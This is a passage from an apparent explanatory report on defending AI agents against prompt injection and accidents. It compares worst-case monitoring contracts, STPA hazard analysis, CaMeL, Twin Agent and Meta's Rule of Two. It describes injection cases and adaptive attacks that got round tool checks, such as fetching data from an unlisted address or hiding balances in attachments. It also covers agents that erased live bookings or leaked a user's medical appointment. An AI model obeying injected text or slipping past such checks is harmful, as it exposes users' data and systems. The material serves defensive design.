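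They would miss the deployment key, which is not part of the model, and the malicious package, whose code runs as soon as the agent installs it. They would also miss every accident in the table, since nobody altered an input. In the half-finished deployment, the damage comes from a step the agent never took, even though every output may be correct.

Lynch and Harang's approach covers much more. They tell designers to assume that prompt injection will succeed, and they follow untrusted text through tools, memory and other agents. But their analysis starts where untrusted input enters the system, so it gives no reason to check the settings file with the wrong database address, which a trusted colleague wrote.

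### Does planning for the worst attacker cover accidents?

A security engineer might call the accident column redundant. An attacker who fully controls the model can make it request anything it could request by mistake. The checks block an action whatever its cause, so if they prevent all harm from that attacker, they also prevent all harm from mistakes.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a version of this. A contract specifies an agent's permitted targets, actions, budget and destinations for its findings, and a monitor checks each action against it. In the paper's example, an agent is looking for weaknesses in a client's website when a hostile page gives it an instruction to send its findings elsewhere. The monitor refuses the request "regardless of why the agent attempted it". The proof holds for any model, as long as every action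 passes through a correct monitor.

Measures against attackers often also prevent accidents. Lynch and Harang recommend isolating code execution from sensitive data, which would also have kept the hotel company's tests away from the live bookings.

Suppose, however, that the team planned only for attackers and never checked the settings file. Its policy lets the agent run the tests and lets the tests write to the database named in the file. It forbids direct delete commands and connections to unknown addresses. An honest user reports a broken search box, and the agent repairs it and runs the tests. The monitor permits the command and the database accepts the valid password, as both were designed to do. The tests then rebuild the table, which erases the bookings.

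Worst-case planning is a good way to enforce a rule that prevents accidents, but the team still has to discover that it needs the rule. The engineer can correctly reply that a complete worst-case analysis would have forbidden this test run, because an attacker who wanted to destroy the bookings could have asked for it. The team could have known this only by finding out which database the tests use, though. Thinking about attackers does little to prompt that check, because it draws attention to the keys a thief would want, and the test command came from a colleague. David and colleagues also exclude from their guarantee any mistakes in writing the policy.

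A policy that only refuses actions also doesn't help when the agent fails to act. David and colleagues' proof covers forbidden actions but not whether a required action ever happens. If the agent stops halfway through a deployment, for example, the monitor has no action to refuse.

### Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers missing actions and doesn't require an attacker. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that STPA models a system as controllers that act on a process and receive feedback from it. Analysts work from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and then to constraints that prevent those actions. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the method is meant for cases in which each component works "as designed",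 like the tests, the password and the monitor above.

STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the hotel company's agent, they could look like this:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent acts when it should not | It deploys an experiment to the live site |
| It fails to act when it should | It leaves a broken version online |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It deploys new code before the database change that the code needs |
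| It stops too soon or continues too long | It changes half of the bookings to a new format and stops |

Analysts would also examine the feedback the agent receives. If only one line in a settings file shows which database the tests use, a sensible constraint is that the test command must identify the database and must not run on the live one.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It lists the people affected and what each values and could lose. In its example, which has no attacker, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The user's interest in privacy leads to a rule that emails must exclude information that should be kept from the recipient. The colleagues'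 interest in timely notice leads to a rule that the agent must email every attendee after each change.

Software outside the agent would enforce such rules by blocking some actions, requiring others, allowing safe ones without user confirmation, and asking the user about uncertain ones. The required actions fill the gap that David and colleagues' contracts leave.

The evidence is preliminary because Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model of the system, not on a working agent. Without the rules, the analysis software quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, but it searched only sequences of limited length.

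STPA takes a lot of work. Doshi and colleagues recommend it for agents with narrow tasks because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. It also can't replace knowledge of the system. A team that never finds out where its tests write data will miss the same hazard in an STPA diagram. But STPA requires analysts to examine every action, including a colleague's test command, so they are more likely to ask where the data goes. If they use a language model to draft the analysis, they have to check that tool too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found that a tampered system description could steer such a tool's results.

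### What the tested defences did

Wang and colleagues ran 62 of their replications with defences taken from incident reports or vendors' fixes. For 25 of these, they also wrote an adaptive variant of the attack, which does the same harm in a form the defence might not recognise. The table adds up the sessions for all five models.

| Defence | Harm in standard tests | Harm in adaptive variants |
|---|---|---|
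| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The rows cover different incidents, so small differences between them mean little, but the sharp rise for tool checks is more informative. Many of these checks recognised only one form of an action. In one replication, a check blocked the web addresses that a site's owner had asked automated programs to avoid. When the researchers moved the data to an address not on the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. In another replication, a check looked for account balances in outgoing messages but did not examine attachments.

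The perfect result for confirmation is probably too optimistic, because the simulated user never got tired and approved only actions that the task required. Doshi and colleagues warn that frequent prompts make people approve without thinking. Even an attentive engineer would probably approve the hotel company's test run unless the prompt named the live database.

Confirmation can also reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with it (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without a defence (40%) and 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking (67%). The other four models completed a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without a defence. The tasks differed, so the figures don't show that confirmation helped those models, but they suggest that how much it reduces task completion depends on how an agent handles a prompt or a refusal.

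### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before every tool call.

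Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of issue 412. The program could be:

```
issue = read_issue(412)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this issue", issue)
send_message("team", summary)
```

The planner writes these lines before anything has opened the issue. A hidden instruction in the issue to deploy some code can distort the summary, but it cannot add a fourth line. The policy is still needed for attacks that use the existing lines. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an injection that makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply the program was going to send anyway. If the values carry tags showing their source, a monitor can block the reply.

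Two groups with competing designs have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo:

| Test | Run by | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environments, adapted version of CaMeL | *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Banking, policies off | *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) | 5 of 622 completed runs | 67–71% |
| Banking, policies on | *The LLMbda Calculus* | 0 of 588 completed runs | 38% |

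Both groups found that CaMeL's strong protection came with a low rate of completed tasks, though they may have used settings that don't suit it. The banking results show that separating the two models stops most of these attacks by itself, and that the policies cause much of the drop in completed tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested CaMeL with its policies off in multi-agent systems. Attack success fell from an average of 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when each agent used it. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Those two models had resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL, so the measured benefit for them was small. But the benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the defence, and the benefit might have been larger against a stronger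 attacker.

All the remaining attacks passed from one agent to another, like the planted instruction that survives in a research agent's summary. In a demonstration with a database of job applicants, hostile text passed between agents made one of them email the applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent used CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel, after which no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

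CaMeL also cannot help much when the user tells the agent to obey untrusted text. One task in the banking tests was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, and an attacker exploited this. An engineer who asks a coding agent to fix an issue "as the reporter describes" gives the reporter similar power over the agent.

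Planning before reading is awkward for coding agents, because they often discover the next step in the code. *Twin Agent* (2026) offers a more flexible design, in which one agent explores untrusted material and sends only short hints to a second agent that can act. This design preserved much of the agent's usefulness in tests that included coding tasks with injected instructions, but it has no formal guarantee.

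None of this would have saved the hotel bookings. The planner would have included the test command because a trusted user wanted the search box repaired, and a policy about untrusted data would have allowed it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler way to limit prompt injection. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

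- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

A successful theft by injection normally needs all three. If a task requires all three, the agent must have supervision from a person or another reliable check.

The hotel company's agent has all three properties. The team could split the agent's work between two sessions, one that reads issues and writes fixes without any credentials, and another that deploys approved versions without reading issues. But an attacker may still have influenced the session that wrote the fix. If the deploying session reads comments in the new code, it is reading untrustworthy input again, which the split was meant to prevent.

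Simon Willison, a programmer whose earlier work helped inspire the rule, objects in *New prompt injection papers* that A and C together can cause harm even without B. For example, a hostile post in an issue tracker could make an agent with no access to secrets close hundreds of other people's issues. Willison acknowledges that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

One of Meta's examples is a coding agent with properties B and C. It can change production systems with little human involvement, and the company filters the data the agent reads by author to keep out untrustworthy text. If the hotel company likewise accepted issues only from its own staff, its agent could still run the tests and delete the bookings. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and this accident involves both.
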